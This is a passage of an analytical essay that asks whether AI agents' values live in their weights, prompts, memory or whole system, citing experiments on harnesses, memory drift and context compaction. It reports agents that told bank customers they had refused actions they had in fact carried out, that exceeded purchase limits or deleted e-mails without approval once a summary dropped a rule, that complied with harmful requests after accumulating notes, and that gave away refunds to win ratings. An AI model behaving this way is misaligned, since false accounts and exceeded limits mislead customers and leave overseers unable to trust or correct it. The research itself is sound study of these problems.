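| Harness | qwen3.8-flash-next | deepseek-v4-flash | gemma-4-31b | deepseek-v4.1-flash | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
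| Pipeline | 91.7 | 88.5 | 93.6 | 88.5 | 90.5 |
| Tool loop | 89.7 | 84.6 | 92.3 | 88.5 | 88.8 |
| Manual by search | 82.1 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 87.8 | 87.3 |
| Long memory | 88.5 | 85.9 | 91.7 | 87.8 | 88.5 |
| Reviewer | 93.6 | 92.9 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 92.1 |
| Best minus worst | 11.5 | 8.3 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 4.8 |

Across all four models combined, the harnesses differ by less than five points. The Qwen model, however, was the most compliant of the four when the harness included a reviewer and the least compliant when it had to search for the rules. Its compliance in those two setups differed by 11.5 points, or about 18 of its 156 cases. The harness made no detectable difference for one of the DeepSeek models.

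The evidence that the four models respond differently to the harnesses is suggestive but not firm. A test of the interaction between model and harness gave p = 0.07, which means that if all four models responded alike, differences at least this large would appear in about 7% of such experiments. Researchers usually require less than 5%. Seven of the eleven groups of rules were also so easy that nearly every harness scored at least 93% on them, which left little room for differences to show.

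The reviewer helped most, cutting violations from 9.6% of episodes with the tool loop to 6.4% (from about 60 to 40 of 624). Huyut had predicted that it would also block permitted actions, but over-refusals stayed at about 1.5%. With the reviewer, the model had to process roughly 1.8 times as much input text. The reviewer made no difference on the 14-day withdrawal rule, probably because it makes the same mistakes with dates as the agent it reviews. Compliance with that rule stayed between 67% and 71% in every harness.

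Huyut then looked at what agents told customers after breaking a rule. Two language models compared the messages with the recorded actions, and Huyut checked a sample of 100 episodes without seeing their verdicts. In 26% of the 287 episodes with a violation, the agent denied an action it had carried out. Typically, a customer asked to withdraw from a credit agreement after the deadline and the agent processed the withdrawal. When the customer then asked for an exception, the agent replied that the period had expired and it couldn't process the request.

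A simpler explanation than deception fits at least some of the cases. The rate was highest, at 41%, in the pipeline, where the model lists its actions before writing its message. In several messages it corrects its date calculation halfway through, when the withdrawal is already on the list. The customer's follow-up also came from a script that assumed the agent had refused, which may have invited a denial. Huyut therefore treats the 26% as approximate. Whatever the cause, someone who read only the conversations would conclude that the agent respects the deadline, even though the bank's records show that it ignores it.

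### How a small average can hide large effects

A harness can affect two models in opposite ways even if it gives both the same instruction. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Harnesses for Inference-Time Alignment over Execution Trajectories*, offer a simple way to picture this. They study success at tasks and not values, but the mechanism carries over. In their account, a model on its own gives every possible course of action some probability, and the harness's guidance multiplies each probability by a weight:

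new probability ∝ old probability × weight

The guidance helps only if good courses of action get more weight on average than bad ones, and this may differ from model to model.

Suppose two purchasing agents run on models X and Y, and each is careful enough to ask new suppliers for references in half of its runs. The firm then changes the harness to give runs of five steps or fewer twice the weight of longer ones. X asks for references in one quick e-mail, so 80% of its careful runs are short, compared with 20% of its careless ones. Its careful runs therefore get an average weight of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8, and its careless ones get 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. This raises X's share of careful runs to 1.8 / (1.8 + 1.2) = 60%. Y researches suppliers at length when it is careful, so its percentages are reversed and its share of careful runs falls to 40%.

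| | Old harness | New harness | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 50% | 60% | +10 points |
| Model Y | 50% | 40% | −10 points |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 0 |

An analysis of these four numbers would attribute none of the variance to the harness, half to the model (X averages 55% and Y 45%), and half to the interaction between model and harness. Yet the two models behaved identically until the firm changed the harness, which made one agent more careful and the other less.

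Gringras's sycophancy results are a real example, in which a fall of 16.8 points for Opus and a rise of 18.8 for Llama average to a rise of one point. The difference between models was less dramatic at the bank, where the search function hurt Qwen but not deepseek-v4-flash. So the studies disagree less than their headline figures suggest. Gringras and Huyut both found small average effects and large differences between particular models, and Dong and colleagues found that the same product can raise one model's score and lower another's. A firm that runs one model in one harness will get the effect for that combination, whatever the average is.

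### When different conduct reflects different values

The harness can have a large and reliable effect on an agent's conduct without changing its values. Under map-reduce, some models answered a question without seeing its options, so their answers are weak evidence of whether their attitude to the user's opinion had changed. At the bank, an agent that can't count fourteen days will break the withdrawal rule however much it cares about rules. When agents had to find the manual's rules by search, they broke rules in 17.1% of the episodes in which the search missed the relevant section and in 10.3% of the others. Missing information could explain that difference even if the agents cared just as much about following the rules.

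The reviewer is harder to classify. When it blocks a payment, the agent has still proposed it, much as the purchasing agent might keep trying to place orders above its limit. But the reviewer is the same model reading the same manual, and it sends its reasons back to the agent. If we treat the whole loop as one decision-maker, it resembles a person who reconsiders an impulse. On the composite view, the agent with a reviewer could be more law-abiding than the agent without one. On the weights view, both have the same values, and the reviewer gives one of them a second chance to apply those values.

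One of Huyut's comparisons comes closer to testing values, because it sets the customer's wishes against the rules. In half of the cases, the customer was in a hurry and threatened to leave, and the system prompt added that the bank judged the assistant on satisfaction and sales. Violations rose from 8.8% to 9.7%, a difference that chance could explain, and the rise did not differ measurably between harnesses. This suggests that the harnesses at the bank mainly changed what the agents knew and what checked them, and perhaps not how they ranked the customer's wishes against the rules. A stronger conflict might have produced a different result.

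Agent-ValueBench measures priorities more directly, but its scores also mix values with work habits. GPT-5.4's score for discomfort with ambiguity rose from 4.08 in the plain loop to 8.48 in Codex. The rise could reflect a new priority, but it could equally come from a programming tool that instructs the model to inspect everything before it acts. The agent would then earn checklist points for following a routine. Changing only that routine in the harness would help distinguish these explanations, as would tasks in which the routine and the value lead to different actions.

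### Results that would favour the weights, the text or the whole system

A better experiment would vary the model, the text and the code separately. For the purchasing agent, the smallest version would have eight configurations, combining two models, two sets of notes and character files, and two versions of the orchestration code. Every configuration would need the same tools, supplier information and scoring method. The tasks would put caution and speed in conflict in many settings, including some unlike anything in the notes.

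If each model kept its ranking of caution and speed through all changes of text and code, that would strongly support the view that values reside in the weights. Security ranked high even when skills put it last, which is a result of this kind, though it comes from a few combinations and one inventory. Similarity between models in one harness would not count as support, since shared tasks can also produce it.

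The text view predicts that both models will rank the two values alike whenever they have the same notes and character file, however the software delivers them. The difference between prompts and skills counts against this. Codex's opposite effects on GPT-5.4 and Kimi also count against it, although Codex brings its own tools and code as well as text.

The whole-system view fits best if the ranking depends on the combination of model, text and code in a way that their separate effects can't predict, and if each combination keeps its ranking across new tasks. GPT-5.4 followed a skill perfectly in Codex and hardly at all in OpenClaw, which is consistent with this view. But the study tested those combinations on only one family of tasks, and at the bank the evidence for such interactions fell just short of the usual standard.

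An interaction between model and harness would still not refute every version of the weights view. On the conditional reading, two models that react in opposite ways to the same harness have different patterns of response, each fixed by its model's weights. Such experiments can show that a model's ranking of values changes with the harness, but they can't settle whether "values" should refer to the ranking or to the pattern that produces it.

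## Experiments on stored memory and on undoing a change

The experiments on agent software compared complete harnesses at a single moment. The purchasing firm's agent changed gradually over three months, while its weights and character file stayed the same. Its memory store seems the most likely cause because it grew during that time. This explanation would be supported if notes alone can shift an agent's decisions and removing them reverses the shift.

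### Personal habits in professional decisions

In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether facts about a user's private life alter the settings an agent chooses at work. In one of their 105 scenarios, the user asks the agent to merge a large product catalogue, and the agent must decide how thoroughly to check the data first. Its memory includes a note that the user skims novels. This is irrelevant to the catalogue, but an agent with such memories may choose the quick check instead of the comprehensive one.

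The memories in each scenario expressed one of five traits: impatience, thrift, a taste for simplicity, comfort with risk, or self-reliance. The tasks came from seven fields, including healthcare, finance and law. Each model ran every scenario five times without memories, five times with neutral memories and five times with memories that expressed the trait. For each run the researchers calculated a degradation rate:

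r = |D| / |P*|

Here P* is the set of settings that matter for the task, D is the subset whose values were worse than in the matching run without memories, and the bars mean "number of". In the catalogue scenario, P* contains the thoroughness of the check, the search for duplicates, and whether to save a copy for undoing the merge. In one pair of runs, two of these three settings got worse, so r was 2/3. The drift is the rate with the trait minus the rate with neutral memories.

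| Model | Neutral memories (%) | Memories with a trait (%) | Drift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.0 | 83.0 | 78.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.5 | 79.7 | 74.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.9 | 72.3 | 64.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12.0 | 70.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 8.1 | 66.0 | 57.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.0 | 50.0 | 43.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.2 | 40.7 | 34.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.2 | 38.3 | 33.1 |

Neutral memories had little effect. This is consistent with the simulated bank experiment, where eighty harmless entries of customer history hardly affected how well agents followed the rules.

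The researchers got these figures by pasting the memories directly into the prompt. In another test, a simulated user mentioned the habit in conversation, and one of three memory products (Mem0, MemPalace or SimpleMem) selected what to store and retrieve. Degradation rates in this test were 35 to 41% for GPT-5.4 and 71 to 73% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The products often stored a preference without its personal context, so a remark about eating quickly could reach the model as a general liking for speed.

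Some of the drift came from words that the memories and the task had in common, such as a memory about a "quick" routine and a setting called "quick". When the researchers paired each set of memories with a different task that shared none of its terms, the drift fell from 74 to 63 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 43 to 18 for GPT-5.4.

The researchers also used explicit instructions, such as to be hasty or the opposite, to extract a direction like a persona vector from the activations of Llama 3.3 70B. The memories moved the activations along the same direction, although they contained no instructions. Pushing the activations back restored the correct setting in 49 of 66 calls that had drifted. The memories caused the change through a representation that was already in the weights.

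The rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because a language model rewrote the scenarios over four attempts to produce as much drift as possible. The average drift score, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 1.86 at the first attempt to 3.88 at the last. Dabas and colleagues call the result a worst-case stress test. They also found similar weaknesses in real tools. An automated scan flagged 608 of 6,062 public tools as vulnerable, and the researchers could induce drift in 42 of 50 flagged tools they sampled, compared with 3 of 50 unflagged tools. In one case the agent made a project containing regulated health software public instead of private.

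It is less clear whether any of this is a change of values. If an agent puts the user's wishes first and wrongly infers that this user wants speed everywhere, it has a false belief, but its priorities haven't changed. Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories lowered its rate only from 50% to 33%, so the misunderstanding, if it is one, is hard to correct. A language model wrote the memories as test material, so the experiment does not show that an agent would accumulate such notes through its own work.

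### Harmless work and harmful requests

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents write their own notes. After each task, the software condensed the record of the agent's actions into a short note and stored it. On a new task, it retrieved the three most relevant notes and added them to the context. The weights of the seven models never changed, and every task in the learning phase was harmless. Some agents learned on simulated websites and others in a simulated household.

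The agents then received harmful requests. The attack success rate was the share of these requests that they carried out, as judged by GPT-4o. In one version of the experiment, the notes came from a fixed set of earlier tasks. The rate rose for all seven models on all three tests, by 6 to 14 percentage points on 100 harmful browser tasks, 3 to 12 in the household test, and 2 to 7 on a larger set of web cases.

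In the other version, the agents kept adding notes as they worked. Here the researchers also tested whether the notes mattered or only made the prompt longer, by removing the retrieved items and lengthening the system instructions by the same amount.

| Model | Before learning (%) | With retrieved notes (%) | Notes replaced by longer instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
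| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

These results are for the browser tasks, but in the household tasks the rate without notes was also within about three points of its starting value. This is the best evidence so far that memory can carry a change that builds up in use, because the same weights gave almost the original rates once the notes were gone. The control is imperfect because GPT-4o, which wrote the replacement text, added clarifications and constraints to the instructions that may have made the agents more careful. With the longer instructions, Claude's household rate was 26.8%, below its starting rate of 30.1%.

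Annotators examined the cases in which notes about harmless work turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of these notes described how to do something, either a general routine, such as opening a container and putting something inside, or an action that is harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, such as lighting a flame. They didn't teach the agent when to decline, and retrieving more items raised the rate of unsafe responses further.

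In some cases, though, the notes only fixed the format of the agent's output so that it could write a valid plan, which it had failed to do without them. Such fixes accounted for 39% of the changed household cases for Claude but at most 17% of the browser cases for any model. An agent that becomes able to carry out a harmful request has gained competence, but its priorities may be the same.

Another experiment, which bears more directly on priorities, mixed harmful tasks into the learning phase and controlled which records the agent kept. Records of carrying out such tasks made GPT-4o less safe than harmless notes alone did. Records of refusing them held the attack success rate down, but the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks. Notes could therefore make the agent more likely either to do what the user asks or to decline, much as the purchasing agent's notes may shift its balance between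 speed and caution.

Over more than 800 steps of harmless web tasks, Qwen3-32B's attack success rate rose from about 52% to over 55% and stayed there. The rise was small, and Zhao and colleagues point out that deployed agents may run for far longer and in settings unlike their benchmarks.

### Five layers and what an observer can see

If notes carry the change, restoring another part of the agent should leave the change in place. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, builds a framework around this possibility. It divides an agent into five layers:

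1. Pretraining, which produces the base model.
2. Post-training alignment, which turns the base model into an assistant.
3. Self-narrative, meaning character files and role prompts.
4. Memory.
5. Weight-level adaptation, meaning changes to the weights after deployment, for instance when an agent trains on its own records.

Orchestration code is part of the rule that determines the agent's next state from its current one, rather than a layer of its own.

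The total drift between two times t₀ and t₁ is a weighted sum over the layers:

D(t₀, t₁) = Σ α_ℓ · d_ℓ(z_ℓ(t₀), z_ℓ(t₁))

Here z_ℓ is the state of layer ℓ, d_ℓ measures how much that layer has changed, and α_ℓ expresses how much the layer matters for safety. People who oversee the agent see only some of its files, logs and behaviour, and the observed drift D_obs is the distance between what they saw at t₀ and at t₁. Suppose the purchasing agent's notes have changed by 0.6 since March, nothing else has changed, and α is 1 for every layer. The drift is then 0.6, but if the firm compares only the character files, the observed drift is zero.

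Tallam also gives each layer a governance load, a rough score for how hard it is to keep under control:

g = μc(1 − r) / (o + ε)

- μ is how often the layer changes.
- c is how strongly it affects the layers and behaviour downstream.
- r is how easily someone can reverse a change.
- o is how easily people can observe it.
- ε is a small constant, here 0.05, that prevents division by zero.

The first four run from 0 to 1. For memory, Tallam uses μ = 0.70, c = 0.80, r = 0.35 and o = 0.55, so

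g = 0.70 × 0.80 × (1 − 0.35) / (0.55 + 0.05) = 0.364 / 0.60 ≈ 0.61.

The self-narrative changes most often but scores only 0.02, because anyone can read an edit to a character file and reverse it. Weight-level adaptation scores highest, at 0.90.

Tallam made up these inputs for illustration, so the scores are not measurements. Memory still ranks high under some changes to them. If the firm read the notes so carefully that o rose to 0.95, memory's load would be 0.364, still far above the character file's. If an agent's weights never change after release, μ and the load are both zero for weight-level adaptation, and memory has the highest load of all the layers.

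The last quantity measures how much of a change survives an attempt to undo it. Let R_k be the operation that restores layers 1 to k to their earlier state and leaves the rest alone. The hysteresis ratio is

H_k = D(x(t₀), R_k(x(t₁))) / (D(t₀, t₁) + ε)

where x is the state of the whole agent. The word comes from physics, where hysteresis means that a system's present state depends on its history. A ratio near 0 means that the restoration undid nearly all of the drift, and a ratio near 1 means that it undid almost none.

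### Restoring the character file

Tallam then measured a ratio of this kind in an agent running on GPT-4.1 mini. The agent's original character file described careful reasoning that acknowledges uncertainty, and an edited file described concise, decisive answers with few caveats. In a memory phase, the agent encountered users who repeatedly preferred speed and confidence, and its software decided whether to store these interactions. Finally, Tallam restored the original file and kept the memory. In each condition, the agent answered five high-stakes questions, such as what to do about a suspicious payment or whether to approve a vendor's contract, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers.

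| Condition | Decisive trait | Bias towards action | Thoroughness | Awareness of uncertainty | Match with current file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original file, no memory | 2.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited file, no memory | 7.0 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited file with memory | 7.0 | 6.4 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Original file restored, memory kept | 5.4 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

After the restoration the trait score was 5.4, compared with 2.0 at the start, so the share of the change that survived was

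(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

The same calculation gives 0.65 for the bias towards action and 0.94 for thoroughness. Anyone who read the restored file would have expected the careful agent, but the agent's answers no longer matched the file. Restoring the visible text does not restore the agent if its memory also carries the change.

The measurement is weak because it rests on five tasks, one small model and a judge that is also a language model. The trait may also be a matter of style, since a concise answer with few caveats can reflect the same priorities as a long one. Bias towards action is closer to a value, but its score also comes from written answers, not from the agent's actions.

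The experiment also didn't test agents that had accumulated memory under an unedited file. The agents with memory had all gathered their notes from users who liked speed, and such notes would probably have made an agent more decisive even without the edit. The experiment therefore supports the claim that notes can sustain a trait against a contrary character file, but it doesn't show that the notes preserved the effect of the edit. The first claim is the relevant one for the purchasing agent, whose notes about pleased employees accumulated without any edit to its file.

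A later pilot in the same paper used ten tasks, no judge, and two models from different companies, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Tallam used numerical representations of meaning to compare each answer with an unmodified agent's. For both models, the answers after the restoration were on average about 0.8 times as far from the unmodified agent's as those before it. But the memory was 50 general technical questions and answers that existed before the run, so it could not have recorded the edit. These notes were short, as were the answers after the restoration, when GPT-4o mini's averaged 575 characters, compared with 1,580 at the start. Tallam accepts that any added text might change answers this much, and that the pilot does not establish memory as the mechanism.

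### A case in which restoring the text worked

Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, investigated an assistant called Paul that began to talk about Paul as someone else. It ran on Claude Opus 4.5 in a customised version of OpenClaw, which activated it at intervals for automatic checks. The software sent the model a description of Paul when a session began but not when the session resumed, though the model still received the whole conversation. When Fraile Navarro reproduced the fault, 37 of 40 sessions failed in some way, for instance by treating Paul as a third party. With the description included on every turn, none of 20 sessions failed. Restoring the description at the next message brought Paul back in all ten sessions where this was tried.

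So restoring a text can completely restore an agent's character. A likely reason for the difference from Tallam's result is that nothing in Paul's conversation conflicted with the description, whereas Tallam's notes favoured the opposite of the restored file. The conversation could even substitute for the description for a while. When Paul had a substantial exchange with a person just before the description disappeared, none of 20 sessions lost the character.

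The study concerns identity rather than values, and it used one model. It also shows that chatting with an agent can be a misleading way to check a repair. Some agents without the description went back to normal conversation after the user contradicted them. But when asked whom the user was talking to, only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, while all 17 agents that had kept the description did.

*ContextEcho* (2026) tracked how far models strayed from their usual assistant manner during long programming sessions, and found that compacting the context (shortening the conversation so far) did not reliably bring them back. The shortened text may pass on some of what caused the change.

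### Separating memory from weights

If the purchasing agent's weights were fixed and the firm restored its March notes along with its other files, code and settings, the same request would produce the March context again, and so the March probabilities. This follows without an experiment. Tallam makes the same point about a planned larger study of 2,700 answers. One of its conditions restores the character file and clears the memory, so the model receives exactly the text that the unmodified agent received, and any remaining difference is due to chance. A comparison with another planned condition, which fills the space with irrelevant text of the same length, is more informative. If the irrelevant text shifts the answers as much as the notes do, the content of the notes isn't the cause.

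An experiment has to test more when the weights can change as well as the memory, as in the system that updates both its harness and its weights. The firm would then have to save the memory and the weights at each date and test them in different combinations, while keeping the character file and the code the same. The percentages here are invented and show the share of new suppliers that the agent asks for references.

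| | March notes | June notes |
|---|---|---|
| March weights | 90% | 55% |
| June weights | 85% | 50% |

In this example, the notes account for 35 points of the change and the weights for 5. If the rate differed between rows but not between columns, the weights would account for the change, and clearing the memory would not undo any of it. If the rate fell only when the June notes were combined with the June weights, neither would account for the change alone, and restoring either one would undo it.

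Comparing models can show what the weights contribute even when the weights never change. Dabas and colleagues gave all eight models the same memories, and every model drifted, by between 33 and 78 points. In each case the change was stored in the memories, and the weights determined how large it was.

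## Which modifications count as a change of values

People who agree that the notes carried a change, and that the weights determined its size, can still disagree about whether any values changed. They disagree about the bearer of the values, and each choice of bearer gives a different list of modifications that count. The purchasing agent could undergo any of the eight modifications below. Suppose each one noticeably alters how often the agent asks new suppliers for references, and nothing else changes at the same time.

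1. Fine-tuning: the provider trains the model further on the firm's orders from last year.
2. Silent upgrade: the provider replaces the model behind the same product name without telling the firm.
3. Prompt edit: the firm's staff add a line to the system prompt that puts delivery dates first.
4. Self-edit: the agent rewrites the page about the careful buyer.
5. Accumulated memories: notes about pleased employees pile up in the memory store.
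6. New tool: the firm connects a supplier directory that marks some suppliers as recommended.
7. Added reviewer: a second call to the same model checks every order and can block it.
8. Lost rule: during a long session the software replaces the conversation with a summary, and the summary omits the rule about references.

| Modification | Weights view | Text view | Conversation or thread view | Whole-system view |
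|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Change | No change: the sentences are the same, though the model responds to them differently | Later conversations start with other values | Change |
| Silent upgrade | Change, or strictly a new bearer, since other weights make another model | No change | A thread continues and may change; a virtual instance ends and another begins | Change |
| Prompt edit | No change: the model faces new circumstances | Change | Later conversations start with other values | Change |
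| Self-edit | No change | Change | Usually no change in the session that makes the edit, since the software loads the file at the start | Change |
| Accumulated memories | No change | Change, if the notes reach the context | No conversation changes, but each new one starts from different notes | Change |
| New tool | No change | Hardly any: the tool's description is text but states no aim | No change: the conversation gains information | Change only if the tool alters the agent's priorities as well as its information |
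| Added reviewer | No change: one model makes both calls | Only the reviewer's instructions are new | The buyer's conversation keeps its values, and the reviewer's is a second bearer | Change, if the reviewer is part of the agent |
| Lost rule | No change | Change if only active text counts, none if a stored copy is enough | Change within a single conversation | Change, until the rule returns |

A silent model upgrade can change what a shopping agent buys. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop with eight products in each of eight categories and had language models choose what to buy. When Gemini 2.5 Flash moved from its preview version to the official release, its purchases shifted substantially between products even though the catalogue was the same. The preview model had favoured the bottom row of the page, and the released model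 favoured the top row.

On the thread view, a conversation in progress during such an upgrade continues with altered preferences. Beckmann and Butlin, who prefer the virtual instance, describe a switch of models as an instant, wholesale replacement of whatever mental states were there, with no reasons behind the change. They grant that brain surgery could conceivably do something similar to one person. Keeling and Street leave open whether two models with slightly different weights could be similar enough to count as psychologically continuous, so a small upgrade might not raise the question.

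The new tool is harder to judge because it changes what the agent knows. Allouah and colleagues describe their models' choices with a formula from economics, the conditional logit. In simplified form, the probability of choosing product j is

P(j) = exp(U_j) / Σ_k exp(U_k), with U_j = Σ_i β_i · x_ij

Here x_ij is feature i of product j, such as its price, rating or label, and β_i is the importance the agent gives that feature. For Claude Sonnet 4, the β for an "Overall Pick" label was about 1.06, which multiplies the odds of a purchase by e^1.06, or about 2.9. If the agent would choose a product 10% of the time without the label, the odds are 1 to 9. The label raises them to 2.9 to 9, so the agent would choose the product about 24% of the time.

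A directory that marks suppliers as recommended changes the x's. The agent orders differently but gives recommendations the same importance as before. An instruction can change the β's. When Allouah and colleagues told the models to ignore position and put price first, the models became much more sensitive to price and less influenced by the label, though they still favoured certain positions on the page. Defenders of the whole-system view can use this difference to separate new priorities from new information. The method works only where someone can list the features that matter. It also picks up β's that few people would call values, such as a model's preference for the top row.

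The lost rule is a particular problem for the thread view. After the software shortens a conversation, the next instance receives a summary instead of the full history that Chalmers requires of a successor. Under a strict reading of his definition, a new thread begins at that point, so no thread has lost a rule. If a good summary counts as the history, the same thread continues, and its priorities may have changed.

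### Certified or cheap: an invented example

The views differ most clearly in an example with invented numbers. The agent has to choose between a certified supplier and a cheaper, uncertified one. Prompt A stresses certification and prompt B stresses cost. Let a be the choice of the certified supplier, c_A and c_B two contexts that differ only in the prompt, θ the original weights, and θ′ the weights after fine-tuning.

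| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | π_θ(a \| c_A) = 0.90 | π_θ(a \| c_B) = 0.60 |
| Fine-tuned weights | π_θ′(a \| c_A) = 0.60 | π_θ′(a \| c_B) = 0.60 |

Suppose the operator replaces prompt A with prompt B, the provider then fine-tunes the model, and finally the operator restores prompt A.

| Step | Certified supplier chosen | Weights view | Text view | Conversation or thread view | Whole-system view |
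|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A to prompt B | 90% to 60% | No change | Change | New conversations hold other values | Change |
| Fine-tuning under prompt B | 60% to 60% | Change | No change | No difference between conversations before and after | Depends on whether unused prompts count |
| Prompt B back to prompt A | 60% to 60% | No change | Change, back to the original values | No difference | No change in conduct |

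The managers would notice only the prompt edit, because the pattern of orders in the log stays the same afterwards. On the weights view, the edit did not change the agent's values, because π_θ already gave 0.90 for one context and 0.60 for the other. The fine-tuning did change them, because π_θ′ and π_θ give different probabilities in c_A, although nobody was using that context at the time. After the original prompt is restored, the agent has its original values back on the text view, yet it still chooses the certified supplier only 60% of the time.

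Someone who holds the whole-system view has to decide whether an agent's values are only its present conduct or also include how it would respond to other instructions. If only present conduct counts, the fine-tuning did not change the agent's values, and it is hard to explain why restoring the prompt fails. If responses to unused prompts also count, the fine-tuning counts as a change, but the whole-system view then shares a problem with the weights view, because no finite test covers every context.

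It is also unclear from these numbers which value the fine-tuning changed. Before the fine-tuning, changing the prompt moved the rate by 30 points, and afterwards it had no effect. If the agent, with no instruction about suppliers, chose the certified one 60% of the time both before and after, its own preference for certificates would be unchanged, and the fine-tuning would have removed its responsiveness to the operator.

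The order of the steps also affects which one accounts for the change. If the fine-tuning comes first, under prompt A, the rate falls from 90% to 60% at that step and the later switch to prompt B changes nothing. If the prompt edit comes first, it accounts for the whole 30-point drop, even though both orders begin with the original weights and prompt A and end with the fine-tuned weights and prompt B. Averaging over the two orders assigns 15 points to each step, but this is a convention, and no experiment on this agent could show that 15 is the true share.

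### Too many changes or too few

The main objection to the whole-system view is that it may make every new instruction count as a change of values, so that "value change" would mean only "change in behaviour". For example, when a port strike begins on Monday, a manager might tell an agent to buy only from domestic suppliers until Friday. If the agent's values are whatever its present configuration makes it do, they change on Monday and change back on Saturday. A human buyer given the same instruction would have the same values all week.

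In the law article *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) come close to the version of the view that is open to this objection. They write that an AI's ultimate objectives emerge from its initial training, later rounds of training, system prompts, user prompts and accumulated memories, and that no single model, instance or thread reliably has them. If user prompts help to create the objectives, every request creates new ones. An order for 400 motors by the twentieth does give the agent a new goal. But values rank goals, and the order doesn't change how the agent ranks speed and caution. A defender of the whole-system view can therefore accept that an agent's goals come from more sources than its values do. The configuration files alone won't show which changes affect the ranking.

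The weights view has the opposite fault: on this view, drift through memory never counts as a change of values, however large it is. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a programming agent on Qwen3-Coder-480B that wrote down strategies from its own work over three rounds of ordinary coding tasks. Before this, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for risky code. With the strategies in its context, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Its weights stayed the same throughout, so the weights view implies that its values did too.

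Shao and colleagues also simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds. Its behaviour was stable until about round 60, when it suddenly worsened. According to the logs, the agent had shortly before granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then seemed to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. If a human clerk started giving away the firm's money after one such reward, her manager would probably say that her priorities had changed. *SEABench (2026)*, a later benchmark, criticises this line of work for comparing agents before and after they learn without establishing which failures the learning caused. The logs in the refund case do suggest a specific cause, but they come from a single simulation.

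On the conditional reading of the weights view, only the agent's conduct drifted, and the firm could still monitor that. But this reading makes value drift impossible in any agent with frozen weights, which includes most deployed agents. Researchers who study memory still need a term for the changes they see in such agents. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents (2026)* uses "goal drift" for behaviour that moves away from the original instructions because of biases accumulated in memory, and "semantic drift" for the distortion of stored information by repeated summarising. On the weights view, both would be changes in the agent's circumstances, although only goal drift concerns what the agent pursues.

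### A definition that counts weights and memory

Some definitions cover both weights and memory. Shao and colleagues also write an agent as a policy π_θ, but their θ includes the model, the memory, the tools and the workflow, meaning the order and arrangement of the model calls. In the invented example, θ stood for the weights alone, so the notes about pleased employees left the policy unchanged. Under the wider definition, each new note produces a new θ and so, formally, a new policy. Redwood Research also treats memory as a place where values can change, in its scenario of an AI system that comes to scheme consistently through updates to its long-term memory.

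Because θ is defined so broadly, nearly everything that happens to an agent changes its policy. Shao and colleagues avoid counting all of these changes by using "misevolution" only for cases in which an agent's changes to itself deviate in unintended ways and lead to undesirable or harmful outcomes. The port strike doesn't qualify, because the manager intended the change.

Counting only changes that are both unintended and harmful serves the purpose of safety, but it's too narrow for a general account of value change. If the purchasing agent's notes made it more careful than anyone had asked it to be, the change wouldn't count because it would be harmless. A manager's deliberate decision to drop all checks wouldn't count either, although it would do more damage. Other repairs are meant to separate changes of value from other changes regardless of whether the result is bad.

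### Requiring that the change persist across tasks

If values are priorities that hold across situations, a change of values should also show across situations. The purchasing agent's new ranking would count only if it appeared with motors, office chairs and cleaning contracts, and still appeared next month. The order to buy from domestic suppliers until Friday rightly fails this test. An instruction to put price first passes, since Allouah and colleagues found its effect in data pooled across eight categories of goods. That seems acceptable, because an agent that puts price first in every purchase has different priorities from one that doesn't, whoever wrote the instruction.

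It is harder to decide whether losing a rule counts as a change of values. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave agents running on seven models a rule early in a session, filled the session with harmless work, let the software shorten the conversation by summarizing it, and then requested something the rule forbade. No model broke a rule with the full conversation in context, but after one summary they did so in 30% of runs. Violations of one rule, a $100 limit on purchases, rose by 43 percentage points. Chen had tightly limited the length of the summaries, and in a separate test violations rose from 7% with 300-word summaries to 28% with 15-word ones.

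The missing text explains most of this. Three other models judged 81 of the shortened conversations, and by majority vote the rule had survived in 18 and disappeared in 63. The agents broke it in none of the 18 and in 40% of the 63. The losses mainly affected rules specific to an organisation, such as the purchase limit, where violations rose from 0 to 50%. For things models tend to refuse anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number, the rise averaged 6 percentage points.

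So an agent that loses the rule about references loses it only for the rest of the session, and the priorities it acquired in training stay mostly intact. It will probably follow the rule again when a new session loads it. By the test of persistence, this isn't a change of values, and that is the right answer for a single incident, even when the damage is permanent. *Lost in Context Compaction (2026)* describes a user who asked an agent to suggest e-mails for deletion but not to act until told to. The summary left out that condition and described the task as deleting e-mails. When the user prompted the agent to continue, it deleted ten without approval.

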